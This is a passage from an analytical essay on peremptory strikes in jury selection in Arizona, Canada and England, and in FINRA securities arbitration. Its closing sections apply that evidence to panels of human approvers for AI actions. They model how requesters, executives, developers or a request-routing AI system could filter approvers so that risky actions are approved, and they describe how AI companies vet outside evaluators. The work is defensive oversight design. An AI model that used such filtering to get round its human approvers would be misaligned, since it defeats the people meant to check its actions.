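Their main measure is the loss rate, which is a group's share of the panels minus its share of the seated juries. In 2019, white people made up 76.6% of criminal panels and 80% of criminal juries, so the non-white loss rate was 3.4 percentage points. In civil cases, it was 2.5 points. By 2022, the rate had fallen by about a third in criminal cases and a sixth in civil cases. The Hispanic loss rate fell sharply in criminal cases but rose in civil ones.

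| Change in seated jurors, 2019 to 2022 | Criminal trials | Civil trials |
|---|---|---|
| People of color | up 6% | up 15% |
| Hispanic jurors | up 15% | down 4% |

These appear to be relative changes. If so, the share of people of color on criminal juries rose from 20% to about 21%, or roughly one extra person for every seven juries of twelve. The lower loss rate is enough to explain that rise, but not most of the larger rise in civil trials, where the loss rate fell by only about 0.4 points while the share of people of color on juries rose by nearly three points. The civil panels themselves must have become more diverse, which ending strikes cannot directly cause.

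Most of the loss also continued without strikes, presumably because judges still excused people for hardship and for cause. This fits evidence from other places that the two sides' strikes partly offset each other. In 2019, Maricopa prosecutors struck Black people at a rate 40% above their share of the panels, while defense lawyers struck them at a rate 57% below it.

The feared disruption did not appear in the court's records.

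| | Before abolition | After abolition |
|---|---|---|
| Hung juries, criminal trials | 27 of 409 (6.6%) | 13 of 195 (6.7%) |
| Mistrials, criminal trials | 23 of 451 (5.1%) | 3 of 195 (1.5%) |
| Charges with a guilty verdict | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Average time to select a jury | 0.72 days | 0.78 days |
| Average length of a criminal trial | 7.0 days | 7.2 days |
| Prospective jurors per seated juror | 4.3 | 3.1 |

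The last three rows compare 2018 and 2019 with 2022, and the later conviction figure includes trials up to April 2023. The most obvious practical gain is in the final row, where the court needed about 37 people instead of 52 for a jury of twelve. This saves money and spares 15 people a trip to the courtroom.

A sample of 195 trials is too small to detect a modest change in the hung jury rate. The true rate could have risen or fallen by about four percentage points. The absence of deadlocks also doesn't show that judges removed every biased juror, because a jury can reach a verdict quickly when several members are biased in the same direction.

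McMurdie and colleagues acknowledge that other things changed between 2019 and 2022. The pandemic may have affected who came to court, and courts began using more questionnaires. From September 2022, the state also offered extra pay to jurors who lost wages while serving on short trials. The comparison is good evidence that courts can run without strikes, but it does not isolate the effect of strikes on diversity.

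### Convictions of Hispanic defendants

Halper and Kashner used New Mexico, which kept strikes, to separate the effect of abolition from changes that affected the whole region. They collected online court records from Maricopa County and New Mexico, and compared jury trials from 2018 to 2021 with trials from 2022 to 2024. For each place and period, they calculated a gap *G*, the conviction rate of Hispanic defendants minus that of other defendants facing the same charges in the same year. Their estimate of the effect is

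(*G* in Arizona after − *G* in Arizona before) − (*G* in New Mexico after − *G* in New Mexico before).

The gap in New Mexico stayed close to zero. In Maricopa County, Hispanic defendants went from about eight percentage points more likely to be found guilty to about six points less likely. The estimated effect is a fall of 13.3 points (95% confidence interval roughly 3.5 to 23). Other versions of the analysis produced falls of about 14 to 17 points.

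Abolition could also have changed which cases went to trial. If Hispanic defendants with weak defenses had stopped pleading guilty because they expected friendlier juries, that alone would have changed the conviction gap. Halper and Kashner found no significant change in how often Hispanic defendants went to trial or pleaded guilty, relative to other defendants. They could not observe the strength of each case's evidence, so they had to assume that any change in it was the same for both groups.

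They also checked trials without a jury, where ending strikes should make no difference, and found no significant change. This check is very weak because there were few such trials. The estimate was a rise of 7.7 points, but the data are consistent with anything from a 36-point fall to a 51-point rise.

Court records did not include defendants' ethnicity, so Halper and Kashner inferred it from surnames. About 93% of defendants had surnames that were either at most 25% or at least 75% likely to belong to a Hispanic person, so errors should be fairly uncommon. Errors would usually make a real gap look smaller, and they could create a false effect only if they changed in Arizona around 2022.

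The lack of data on jurors is a bigger problem. McMurdie and colleagues found that the number of Hispanic jurors on criminal juries rose by 15%. Hispanic jurors had made up less than 20% of those juries, so the increase is at most 0.36 of a seat on a jury of twelve. If the additional Hispanic jurors caused the whole effect, each would have had to narrow the gap by more than 35 points. More plausibly, jurors' opinions changed in ways that counts by ethnicity do not show, or Arizona's new rules on questioning and rehabilitation contributed. New Mexico did not adopt those rules, so the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of ending strikes.

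The reversal of the gap is also strange, because if strikes had simply made juries biased against Hispanic defendants, ending strikes should have brought the gap close to zero. Hispanic defendants may have had better cases than others with the same charges, so a fair jury would convict them less often. But the reversal may also be chance. If the starting gap is treated as exact, the confidence interval for the final gap runs from four points above zero to 16 points below.

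Before 2022, judges whose courtrooms had the largest gaps in one four-year period tended to have large gaps in the next. That link disappeared after abolition, which supports the main finding because it is what one would expect if strikes had caused the gaps. However, the pandemic reduced the number of trials in the last period before abolition, and the resulting noisier estimates for individual judges would also weaken the link. The study shows that Arizona's reforms probably helped Hispanic defendants, but the size of the effect and how much of it came from ending strikes are much less certain.

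### What Arizona's judges and lawyers think

*Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona* (Fradella, Spohn and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 195 people who work in Arizona's legal system. Judges and lawyers differed significantly in their support for the ban and in whether they thought it made fair, representative juries harder to select. Judges who favored it mostly cited efficiency. Trial lawyers regretted losing control over jury selection and thought this had made trials less fair.

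Each group's view matches its interests, since judges manage crowded schedules and lawyers want to win. Lawyers may also overestimate what they lost under the ban, because nobody finds out how a struck juror would have voted. The survey is therefore better evidence of how acceptable lawyers find the ban than of how fair Arizona's juries are.

*Evaluating the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges in Arizona* gives a more favorable account, based on early appeals and interviews with public defenders. It concludes that abolition can work for defendants, largely because Arizona improved juror questioning at the same time. A state that abolished strikes but still let judges rush questioning and rehabilitate biased jurors might get a worse result.

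### Canada and the Stanley trial

In August 2016, Gerald Stanley, a white farmer in Saskatchewan, shot and killed Colten Boushie, a 22-year-old Cree man who had come onto his farm with friends. A jury with no visibly Indigenous members acquitted Stanley of murder and manslaughter in February 2018. Keast-O'Donovan (2022) reports in *A Bandage on A Broken System* that the court summoned 750 people and 178 came, about 20 of them Indigenous, and that the defense used peremptory challenges to remove five who were visibly Indigenous.

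The next month, the government introduced Bill C-75, which abolished peremptory challenges for both sides from September 19, 2019. The bill also let judges, instead of jurors, decide challenges for cause, and allowed judges to make a juror stand aside to maintain public confidence in the justice system.

Keast-O'Donovan argues that the public focused too narrowly on strikes. The court drew jurors from a vast district where some towns are hundreds of miles from the courthouse and have no permanent road to it. Even if all 178 people who came had been able to serve, a random jury of twelve would have had about a 23% chance of including no Indigenous members. That chance would have been 2% if Indigenous people had made up 28% of the group, as they do in the nearby city of North Battleford. The strikes still mattered at this trial, because five Indigenous people came up for selection and might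 have served without them.

Jury selection for Pardeep Singh Chouhan's murder trial began on the day Canada's law abolishing peremptory challenges took effect. He argued that abolition violated his right to an independent and impartial jury. In *R. v. Chouhan* (2021), eight of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine justices found abolition constitutional, and seven agreed that it applied to his trial, according to the court's summary. Only Justice Côté would have struck it down.

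The Asper Centre's *R v Chouhan* explains that the justices tested whether a trial was fair by asking if a reasonable and fully informed person would fear that the new process produced biased juries. Justices Moldaver and Brown thought such a person would not, because jury lists, random selection, challenges for cause and the judge's new power still protected defendants. *Criminal Code amendments to jury selection process are constitutional* (Raymer, 2021) quotes their view that strikes "undermined the randomness of jury selection". They considered randomness an important guarantee of independence and impartiality, and added that nobody could trace the effect of strikes on verdicts.

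Randomness strongly protects independence, because neither side can assemble a jury that suits it. It does less for representation, since a random draw from a skewed group produces skewed juries. The court had ruled in 2015 that provinces only need to make reasonable efforts to draw names from broad lists and deliver the notices. Justice Martin warned her colleagues against giving randomness too much weight. Moldaver and Brown, joined by the chief justice, cautioned judges against using the new power to make juries more diverse. Canada therefore stopped lawyers from using peremptory challenges to remove Indigenous jurors, but did little to bring more of them to court.

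Researchers may never learn how abolishing peremptory challenges affected Canadian juries. Most provinces do not record jurors' race, and Keast-O'Donovan reports that Saskatchewan makes it illegal to provide such data.

### The minority defendant's case for strikes

Groups that represent minorities disagreed about abolition in *Chouhan*. CBA National's *Why are we eliminating peremptory challenges?* reports that the Canadian Association of Black Lawyers wanted to keep strikes to protect Black defendants, while Aboriginal Legal Services wanted to end them because lawyers persistently used them to exclude Indigenous jurors. Both could be right about the people they represent, since a Black defendant may need to remove a juror who seems prejudiced, and an Indigenous victim's family may see the defense remove every Indigenous juror.

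Gordon McCloud made a similar argument for keeping strikes in her opinion in *State v. Bell*. A Black defendant may be convinced from experience that a juror is racist but have no evidence that would persuade a white judge, which makes a challenge for cause useless. She argued that abolishing strikes would do the most harm to the least powerful person in the courtroom and strengthen the prosecutor.

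Canadian lawyers also said that defendants could use strikes to make juries more diverse by removing white jurors, but the possible gain is limited. If a panel of 24 has three minority members, six defense strikes against white panel members raise the average number of minority jurors on a jury of twelve only from 1.5 to 2, even if the prosecution strikes nobody.

The argument that strikes let defendants remove individual prejudiced jurors is better. Its strength depends on how well defendants can recognize those jurors, and experiments suggest that lawyers usually can't do so reliably. But strikes may have value for defendants even when they don't improve the jury. Richard Bell, a defense lawyer in northern Saskatchewan, let his clients, nearly all of them Indigenous, decide whom to strike after a brief look at each person. He thought this built trust and gave them some control over their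 own trials.

Keast-O'Donovan cites a 2019 survey of 59 Canadian lawyers in which more than 93% of defense lawyers and 70% of prosecutors expected the abolition of peremptory strikes to harm jury trials. The prosecutors' answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that strikes mainly protect defendants. The lawyers were making predictions shortly after the decision to abolish strikes, not reporting experience with the new system.

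Joshua Sealy-Harrington, a lawyer who took part in *Chouhan* for a civil liberties group, suggested letting only the defense use strikes. That would address Gordon McCloud's concern about the power of the state, but it would not have changed the Stanley trial, where the defense removed the Indigenous jurors. He also suggested banning strikes against Indigenous jurors or letting judges intervene when they saw a discriminatory pattern. These limits could have prevented the removals in the Stanley trial, but they would require judges to identify jurors' race and police the defense's choices, as Washington's judges already do.

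### England's one-sided abolition

England ended peremptory challenges for a different reason. By the 1980s each defendant had three, and defendants tried together could pool them, so five defendants could remove 15 people, more than a full jury. The government believed that defense lawyers were using pooled challenges to get juries that would acquit. In 1986 an official committee under Lord Roskill recommended ending peremptory challenges in fraud trials, and section 118 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 abolished them in all trials.

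The Crown, however, kept its right to make jurors stand by. The Attorney General's guidelines keep the imbalance small in ordinary trials, but in terrorism and national security cases the prosecution, unlike the defense, can still remove a juror without convincing a judge.

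## Strikes against professional decision-makers: securities arbitration

Unlike jurors, arbitrators who decide disputes between investors and brokerage firms have a stake in being picked again, because they hear cases repeatedly and are paid only when they are chosen. Their past awards are also public. Strikes can therefore change how arbitrators decide as well as who decides. The most detailed study of this system estimates that the selection process costs the average customer about $60,000.

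### How the strike-and-rank rule works

Nearly all American brokerage firms require customers to take disputes to arbitration instead of court. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates the firms under government oversight, runs the arbitrations. It has about 8,100 arbitrators on its roster, according to a rule filing (FINRA, 2026). For most customer claims above $100,000, a computer randomly draws three lists of arbitrators for the hearing location.

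| List | Names drawn | Strikes for each party |
|---|---|---|
| Public arbitrators qualified to chair | 10 | 4 |
| Public arbitrators | 15 | 6 |
| Non-public arbitrators | 10 | 10 |

Non-public arbitrators have past or present ties to the financial industry, and public ones do not. Arbitrators are drawn at random, but not all have the same chance of selection. Under a change announced by FINRA (2025), public arbitrators who cannot chair get two chances to be selected for the second list.

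Each party strikes names for any reason and ranks the rest. FINRA then adds the ranks together, and the available person with the lowest total serves. Suppose a customer and a firm each strike four of the ten possible chairs. If they both strike one of the same people, three names remain. The customer ranks Adams 1, Baker 2 and Clark 5, and the firm ranks them 6, 1 and 2. The totals are 7, 3 and 7, so Baker chairs the panel. Ranking gives the parties more control than jury strikes do, because they can also state their preferences among the people they don't strike.

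With one party on each side, at least two of the ten possible chairs remain after strikes. But every separately represented party gets a full set of strikes, so three parties can eliminate the whole list. The remaining candidates may also be unable to serve. In either case, FINRA can appoint someone at random, whom the parties can challenge only for cause. Such appointments made up just 342 of 30,395 in cases filed and closed between 2020 and 2025.

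### Who gets picked

Jury consultants have to guess how prospective jurors will vote from their attitudes and background, but a brokerage firm can look up what an arbitrator awarded in earlier cases. Firms reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike. Egan, Matvos and Seru studied 4,699 customer cases from 1998 to 2019 in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2025) to find out how much the firms' knowledge matters. The median customer asked for $240,000, and awards averaged 53% of the amount requested.

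They estimated each arbitrator's leaning with a model of the form

award ÷ amount requested = case characteristics + location + year + arbitrator + error.

The case characteristics include the allegations, the financial products, the size of the claim and the broker's record of misconduct. The arbitrator term measures whether an arbitrator awards more or less than others would in similar cases at the same place and time, not whether the awards are correct.

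Many arbitrators had decided only a few cases, so some of the differences between them are due to chance. Adding the arbitrator term to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 19% to 55%, but when the researchers assigned arbitrators to cases at random as a check, it still explained 37%. They therefore shrank their estimates to allow for noise. Even then, an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less, or $33,600 on the median claim.

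For 536 cases, the researchers also had the full random lists, so they could compare the arbitrators who served with others on the same list. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be selected than those who gave above-average ones. If customers and firms were equally good at striking, favoring one side would not help an arbitrator get selected.

A simple example shows why one-sided knowledge matters so much. Suppose the ten arbitrators on a list would award 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of a claim. If both sides know this, the customer strikes the four lowest and the firm strikes the four highest, leaving the two who would award 50% and 60%. If only the firm knows, it strikes the four highest while the customer strikes four at random. If FINRA then picks at random from those left, the expected award is 35%, compared with 55% when both sides know or when nobody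 strikes anyone. The firm's ranking of the remaining arbitrators would lower the expected award further.

Two other findings suggest that the firms' advantage comes from information. Customers who hired lawyers specializing in these arbitrations got arbitrators whose awards were about eight percentage points higher than those of the arbitrators assigned to customers who represented themselves. The two groups of customers may have differed in other ways, so a 2007 rule change is better evidence. It limited each party's previously unlimited strikes to four per list, and the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

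### How competition changes the arbitrators

Arbitrators can also respond to the strikes, since those who know that firms avoid generous arbitrators have a reason to award less. Egan and colleagues built a model to measure this response, because comparing arbitrators with one another would not detect a shift by the whole pool, which leaves the differences between its members unchanged.

In the model, each arbitrator considers some award *b* fair but can commit to a different award *a*. The arbitrator's expected payoff is

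Γ(*a*) × (fee − θ|*a* − *b*|),

where Γ(*a*) is the chance of selection and θ measures how much the arbitrator dislikes departing from a fair award. Firms know every arbitrator's *a* and strike the *k* most generous people on a list of *n*. Customers know nothing about individual arbitrators and strike at random. Anyone outside the top *k* then has a chance of 1/(*n* − *k*) of serving, and anyone in the top *k* has none.

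The researchers set the fee at $1,200 per case and θ at 10,000, so each percentage point of departure from the award an arbitrator thinks is fair costs the arbitrator the equivalent of $100. An arbitrator who thinks 60% is fair and has an 8% chance of selection at that level would have an expected payoff of 0.08 × $1,200, or $96. If lowering the award to 56% raised the chance to 15%, the expected payoff would be 0.15 × ($1,200 − $400), or $120, so the arbitrator would lower it.

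Other arbitrators on the roster have the same incentive, and as they lower their awards, the first arbitrator has to lower his or hers further to keep the advantage. Only their sense of fairness limits the decline. If arbitrators cared only about fees, they would all award as little as possible.

The same competition is useful when both sides are well informed, because an arbitrator at either extreme loses work and so has a reason to move towards the middle. Earlier research on disputes between unions and employers found arbitrators so similar that it hardly mattered which one heard a case. Egan and colleagues point out that this similarity does not prove fairness, since arbitrators who all favored securities firms equally would be just as similar.

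Jury strikes don't create this incentive. A prosecutor who removes people who distrust the police changes that jury, but the people who remain gain nothing by becoming friendlier to the prosecution. In arbitration, strikes in past cases affect customers who have not yet filed a claim. An excellent lawyer can help a customer avoid the worst arbitrators on a list, but the customer still has to choose from a pool whose members have adapted to the firms' preferences.

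Egan and colleagues estimate that if FINRA assigned arbitrators at random and gave the parties no say, the average award would rise from 53% to 61% of the amount requested. The difference is worth about $60,000 per case. About 4.5 percentage points of it come from the firms' advantage in striking arbitrators and 3.5 from the shift in the whole pool. But random assignment would make awards less predictable. If customers knew as much as firms, the average award under the present system would be about 60%, with much less variation.

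The 3.5 points are the less certain part, because nobody can observe what arbitrators would award if they did not care about being selected. The researchers chose θ so that the model reproduced a rise in awards of about five points after the 2007 rule change. If something else contributed to that rise, such as the financial crisis that began around the same time, their value of θ would be wrong. They got similar results when they made the fee 50% more or less important relative to fairness. They also assume that customers know nothing about arbitrators, which is too pessimistic for customers with specialist lawyers.

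### What different rules would do

By the model's estimates, several smaller reforms that sound helpful to customers would hurt them as long as only the firms are well informed.

| Change to the rules | Effect on the average award, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Six strikes instead of four, from a list of ten | −6 |
| Fifteen names instead of ten, with four strikes | +3.7 |
| Fifteen names and six strikes | −0.7 |
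| Double the arbitrators' fee | −6 |
| Cut the fee by 25% | about +1 |

More strikes let a firm remove more of the generous arbitrators, while a longer list makes it harder to remove them all. FINRA made both changes to its list of public arbitrators in 2017, and their effects nearly cancel out in the model. Higher pay strengthens arbitrators' incentive to please firms because it makes selection more valuable. Egan and colleagues suggest that lower case fees combined with a flat wage could reduce this incentive.

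The industry often objects that rules friendlier to customers would encourage them to file meritless claims, hoping to draw a generous arbitrator. Egan and colleagues estimate that a weak claim has an expected payoff of $2,150 under the current system, which is little compared with the cost of arbitration. They add that rules favoring firms discourage good claims as well as bad ones.

In an August 2026 filing, FINRA proposed giving parties more control over appointments. When nobody on a list is left to serve, the parties would normally get a new list to strike and rank instead of a random appointment. When an arbitrator leaves a case, they would usually choose the replacement from a list of three or five names. FINRA argues that giving investors more say protects them, and reports that random appointments have been unpopular. The results of Egan and colleagues suggest that customers who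 know little about arbitrators would do better with a random appointment. The effect would be modest, since random appointments and replacements from the parties' old rankings made up only about 6% of appointments from 2020 to 2025. A random appointee also comes from the existing pool, so the gain from random appointment in any one case would be closer to 4.5 points than to eight.

FINRA already uses random panels without strikes for one type of case, a broker's separate request to erase a customer complaint from the industry's records. A computer picks three specially trained public arbitrators, and the parties can challenge them only for cause. Strikes would be especially risky here because the broker and the firm may both want the complaint erased.

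### The disputed list in *Leggett v. Wells Fargo*

In 2017 the investor Brian Leggett and his company filed a claim against Wells Fargo over losses of more than $1 million. *The Report of the Independent Review of FINRA's Dispute Resolution Services* (Gerold, 2022) reconstructs how the parties got their arbitrators. FINRA's staff first checked the random lists for conflicts of interest and removed two people with financial ties to Wells Fargo, without telling the parties. They then sent out 35 names, including Fred Pinckney's.

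Wells Fargo's lawyer, Terry Weiss, asked FINRA to remove Pinckney for bias instead of using a strike. In 2011, a panel that included Pinckney had ordered Merrill Lynch, another of Weiss's clients, to pay $520,283 to a couple named Postell. During the hearing, Weiss had accused the panel of bias, and Pinckney later criticized him in the press. In a letter supporting his request, Weiss wrote that FINRA had told him "none of the Postell arbitrators would have the opportunity to serve" on his cases. FINRA removed Pinckney the next day.

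The parties then ranked the remaining names. The investors ranked Kenneth Canfield first and Wells Fargo ranked him third, for a total of 4. Robert Lestina got a 3 and a 2, for a total of 5, and Scott Schweber a 2 and a 6, for a total of 8. These three formed the panel. Canfield soon had to leave because his law firm had sued Wells Fargo. FINRA offered three possible replacements, each side struck one, and the third took the seat. In 2019 the panel rejected all the investors' claims and ordered Leggett to pay $51,000 in costs.

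Judge Belinda Edwards of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia threw out the award in January 2022. She found that Wells Fargo and Weiss had manipulated the selection process, and that FINRA had let one lawyer "secretly red line the neutral list", according to extracts in BrokeAndBroker's *Court Finds FINRA Arbitration Process Not Fundamentally Fair* (2022). Her other grounds included perjured testimony and the panel's refusal to postpone the hearing.

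The Georgia Court of Appeals voted 3–0 that August to reverse her decision, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo wins appeal of controversial court decision* (2022). ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo Wins Appeal in FINRA Arb Case* (2022) quotes the court as writing, "Nothing indicates that Wells Fargo manipulated the arbitrator pool".

FINRA had meanwhile hired the law firm Lowenstein Sandler to investigate. Gerold, who led the review, concluded in June 2022 that there had been no secret agreement. His team interviewed 29 people, examined more than 150,000 documents and analyzed FINRA's log of removals, which showed that none of the Postell arbitrators had been improperly removed. Pinckney was also on the original list, which counts against a standing agreement to leave him off. The evidence about the alleged conversation is weaker. Weiss said it took place in July 2012, but FINRA's phone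 records went back only to September 2014, and he gave Wells Fargo's outside lawyers two different names for the manager he said he had spoken to.

The review recommended that FINRA's rules describe the staff's conflict check, according to a rule notice published by Justia (2023). An accounting firm tested the selection software in 2006, but Gerold found no outside review since. In InvestmentNews' *Law firm hired by Finra bats down criticism of its selection*, lawyer Adam Gana called for FINRA to make the software fully transparent and to explain how and why it removes arbitrators.

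FINRA's later treatment of the Postell panel gave other arbitrators reason to be cautious even without a secret agreement. It dropped all three members from its roster within months of their award against Merrill Lynch and reinstated them a year later, about two weeks after a critical Bloomberg article. Staff told Gerold that they had acted because of the panel's conduct, not its award, and he believed them, but an arbitrator reading the article could not have known that.

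Ordinary strikes can also keep an arbitrator from getting work. Between 2010 and April 2022, Pinckney appeared on 77 lists, parties struck him from 45 of them, and he received one appointment. The figures include lists from before the Merrill Lynch award and don't show which side struck him, so they cannot prove that firms punished him for it. But the rules would let firms use strikes to punish an arbitrator for a large award without giving a reason.

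## Who could strike or filter randomly chosen approvers of AI actions

Suppose AI systems do most of an organization's work, but people must approve major actions, such as a very large payment or a change to the systems' safety controls. If the organization draws the approvers by lot, nobody can pick friendly ones. But someone may still be able to remove unfriendly approvers after the draw, as lawyers do with jurors. With a panel of three, a requester who can remove approvers may be about twelve times as likely to get unanimous approval for a bad request.

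An approver is a person whose consent an AI system needs before it may carry out an action. The EU's AI Act already requires something similar in one narrow area. Under Article 14, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The article does not require them to be chosen at random.

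Evidence on juries and arbitrators supports only inferences about AI approvers, because the settings differ. A trial has two opposing sides, while a request for approval often has only one, the unit that wants the action to go ahead. Approvers would also probably serve many times, so a requester could learn how each tends to vote, as brokerage firms do with arbitrators. Both differences make removing approvers more dangerous than removing jurors.

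### What one-sided strikes are worth

Suppose 20% of eligible approvers would approve a particular risky request that everyone else would refuse. If the organization draws three approvers and nobody can remove them, the chance that all three would approve the request is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Now suppose the organization draws six people and lets the requester strike three. A requester who knows everyone's leanings strikes the strict people first, so the panel is entirely lenient whenever the six include at least three lenient people. If *L* is the number of lenient people among the six, the chance of that is

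P(*L* ≥ 3) = 1 − 0.8⁶ − 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵ − 15 × 0.2² × 0.8⁴ ≈ 9.9%.

If a majority vote is enough, the six need to include only two lenient people, and the chance rises to 34%.

An opponent with three strikes would use them on lenient people. If the organization draws nine people and each side strikes three, the requester needs at least six lenient people among the nine for unanimous approval and at least five for a majority. Either is less likely than winning the same approval from three people drawn at random.

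| How the panel of three is selected | Unanimous approval | Majority approval |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw, no strikes | 0.8% | 10% |
| Six drawn, requester strikes three | 9.9% | 34% |
| Six drawn, requester strikes three using guesses that are right 70% of the time | 2.6% | 20% |
| Nine drawn, requester and opponent strike three each | 0.3% | 2% |

In the third row, the requester guesses each person's leaning about as accurately as the professional consultants in the study by Murthy and colleagues predicted mock jurors' choices. In the other rows, leanings are either known exactly or don't matter. Poor information removes most of the requester's advantage under a unanimity rule but much less of it under majority voting. If an organization let the requester see every approver's past votes, the chances would move back towards those in the second row.

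Larger panels help. If the requester strikes three of eight approvers and the remaining five must all agree, a bad request has a 1% chance of approval. If only a majority of the five must agree, the chance is 20%, compared with 6% without strikes.

### Who could hold the power

Few organizations would give a requester a formal right to strike approvers. But ordinary administrative decisions about who is eligible, qualified or available can give the same power to whoever makes them, and several parties have good reasons to make such decisions.

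| Party | Powers to guard | Ordinary reason for having them |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Eligibility lists, non-renewal | Someone must decide who can serve and for how long |
| Unit requesting the action | Requests for recusal, resubmission | It may know of a conflict of interest, or may have improved a refused request |
| Developer of the AI | Competence tests | It knows how the system works |
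| AI system that routes requests | Scheduling, reassignment | Approvers fall ill or miss deadlines |
| Security vetters | Clearances | Some requests contain secrets |
| Regulators | Eligibility standards, disqualification | The public needs protection from unfit approvers |

Executives have the broadest power because they can shape the pool before any draw. Suppose the pool has 100 people, 20 of them lenient, and a new eligibility rule happens to exclude half of the strict people and none of the lenient ones. Lenient people then make up a third of the pool. A bad request now has a 3.7% chance of unanimous approval and a 26% chance of a majority, and the rule affects every future request. Each draw would still be random, so an auditor who checked only the draws would find nothing wrong. Most of the imbalance in Harris County's juries arose in the same way, before the lawyers asked any questions.

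If approvers serve renewable terms, executives can also influence the people they keep. An approver who wants another term has a reason to refuse less often, like an arbitrator who needs firms to select him again. A single fixed term removes most of that incentive. The organization then loses experienced approvers, although former ones could train their replacements.

The unit that wants the action has the strongest motive to remove approvers, but it may also know of conflicts that nobody else does, such as an approver's past quarrel with the project's manager. It should therefore be able to request a recusal. If it can also decide whether the recusal happens, it has the power to strike approvers. Resubmission is a less obvious way to filter them. A unit that improves a refused request deserves another review, but if it gets new approvers each time, it can resubmit until it draws ones who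 will accept the request.

The AI's developer is a natural choice to write the competence test, since approvers need to understand what the system can do and how it fails. But if the test instead graded people on whether they agree with the developer about which actions are safe, it would fail the people most likely to refuse. Death qualification raises the same problem for juries. The developer also has a commercial interest in approvals if refusals make its product less useful.

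An AI system that routes requests could change the panel unintentionally. Suppose it reassigns a request whenever an approver takes more than an hour. Careful people read more slowly and ask more questions. If strict approvers miss the deadline half the time and lenient ones never do, a third of those who finish in time are lenient, which has the same effect as the eligibility rule above. The reason for each reassignment would be true and look neutral. The system would also have the best record of how everyone votes, so the organization should not let it use that record to decide who gets a request.

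As in English jury vetting, security vetters can remove someone without explaining why, because the explanation may be secret. An organization can reduce the risk that vetters use this power to shape a panel by vetting the whole pool before anyone knows which requests each person will judge. A vetter could still filter the pool, but could not wait to see the panel and then withdraw one approver's clearance.

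Regulators are usually better placed than executives to keep the eligibility list, because they are not asking for approval. Courts, not prosecutors, draw jurors for much the same reason. But a government may be the organization's customer or may want a particular action to go ahead. In that case, a regulator who could disqualify an approver soon after an unwelcome vote would be as dangerous as an executive who could do the same.

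These powers can also combine. If the eligibility rule raises the share of lenient approvers to a third and the requester can then strike three of the six approvers drawn, a bad request has a 32% chance of unanimous approval and a 65% chance of majority approval. An organization that checked each power separately might accept both as modest, so it should count how many of these powers a single executive, company or AI system controls.

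### When removal is justified

Some removals improve a panel, most clearly those for conflicts of interest. An approver who owns shares in a supplier should not vote on its contract, and someone who reports to the head of the requesting unit should not judge that unit's work. An outsider can verify these conflicts without asking how the person would vote.

Removing an approver for incompetence is also legitimate, but incompetence is easy to confuse with disagreement. An approver who cannot explain what a request would do is probably not competent to judge it, while one who understands the request and thinks it too risky may be wrong but is doing the job. The organization can make this confusion less likely by giving everyone the same test, with the same pass mark, before the draw.

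Bad faith covers bribery, leaking secrets and voting without reading the request. An approver who refuses everything is harder to judge, because the person may have decided never to approve anything, or the organization may have made many bad requests. A neutral body could compare the approver's record with the votes of others who saw the same requests. It should look just as closely at people who approve everything, because the requester has no reason to report them.

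If approval must be unanimous and 10% of the pool refuses everything, 27% of random panels of three will contain at least one such person and reject even an excellent request. Drawing four people and letting the requester strike one lowers that chance to 5%, which is the best argument for giving requesters strikes. But it also raises a bad request's chance of approval from 0.8% to 2.7%. Majority voting without strikes lowers the chance of obstruction to 2.8%, but gives a bad request a 10% chance of approval.

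When an AI action can't be undone, an organization should probably accept more obstruction and rely on removing approvers for proven bad faith. For routine actions with limited harm, majority voting makes more sense than giving strikes to one side.

### How AI companies choose outside evaluators

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators check their safety work from inside their offices. The companies choose these evaluators instead of drawing them by lot, and the evaluators do not approve AI actions. Still, the agreements between them show which powers companies keep when they invite outsiders to judge their work.

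In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the qualities evaluators need, and rules out anyone who holds equity in the company under evaluation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, whose access resembles that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact material in certain categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

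The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels. At the lowest, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. METR has the highest level, but Anthropic still normally withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR staff outside the team, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, cannot take part in the team's work. That separation protects Anthropic's secrets and might also protect the team from colleagues who want to stay on good terms with the company.

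OpenAI followed in November with four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for cool-off periods, disclosing conflicts of interest and settling disputes. The term most like a strike appears in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each staff member who will work inside the company, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are all legitimate grounds, but OpenAI, the company being evaluated, decides whether they apply.

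| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |

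OpenAI also controls much of what evaluators learn. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work.

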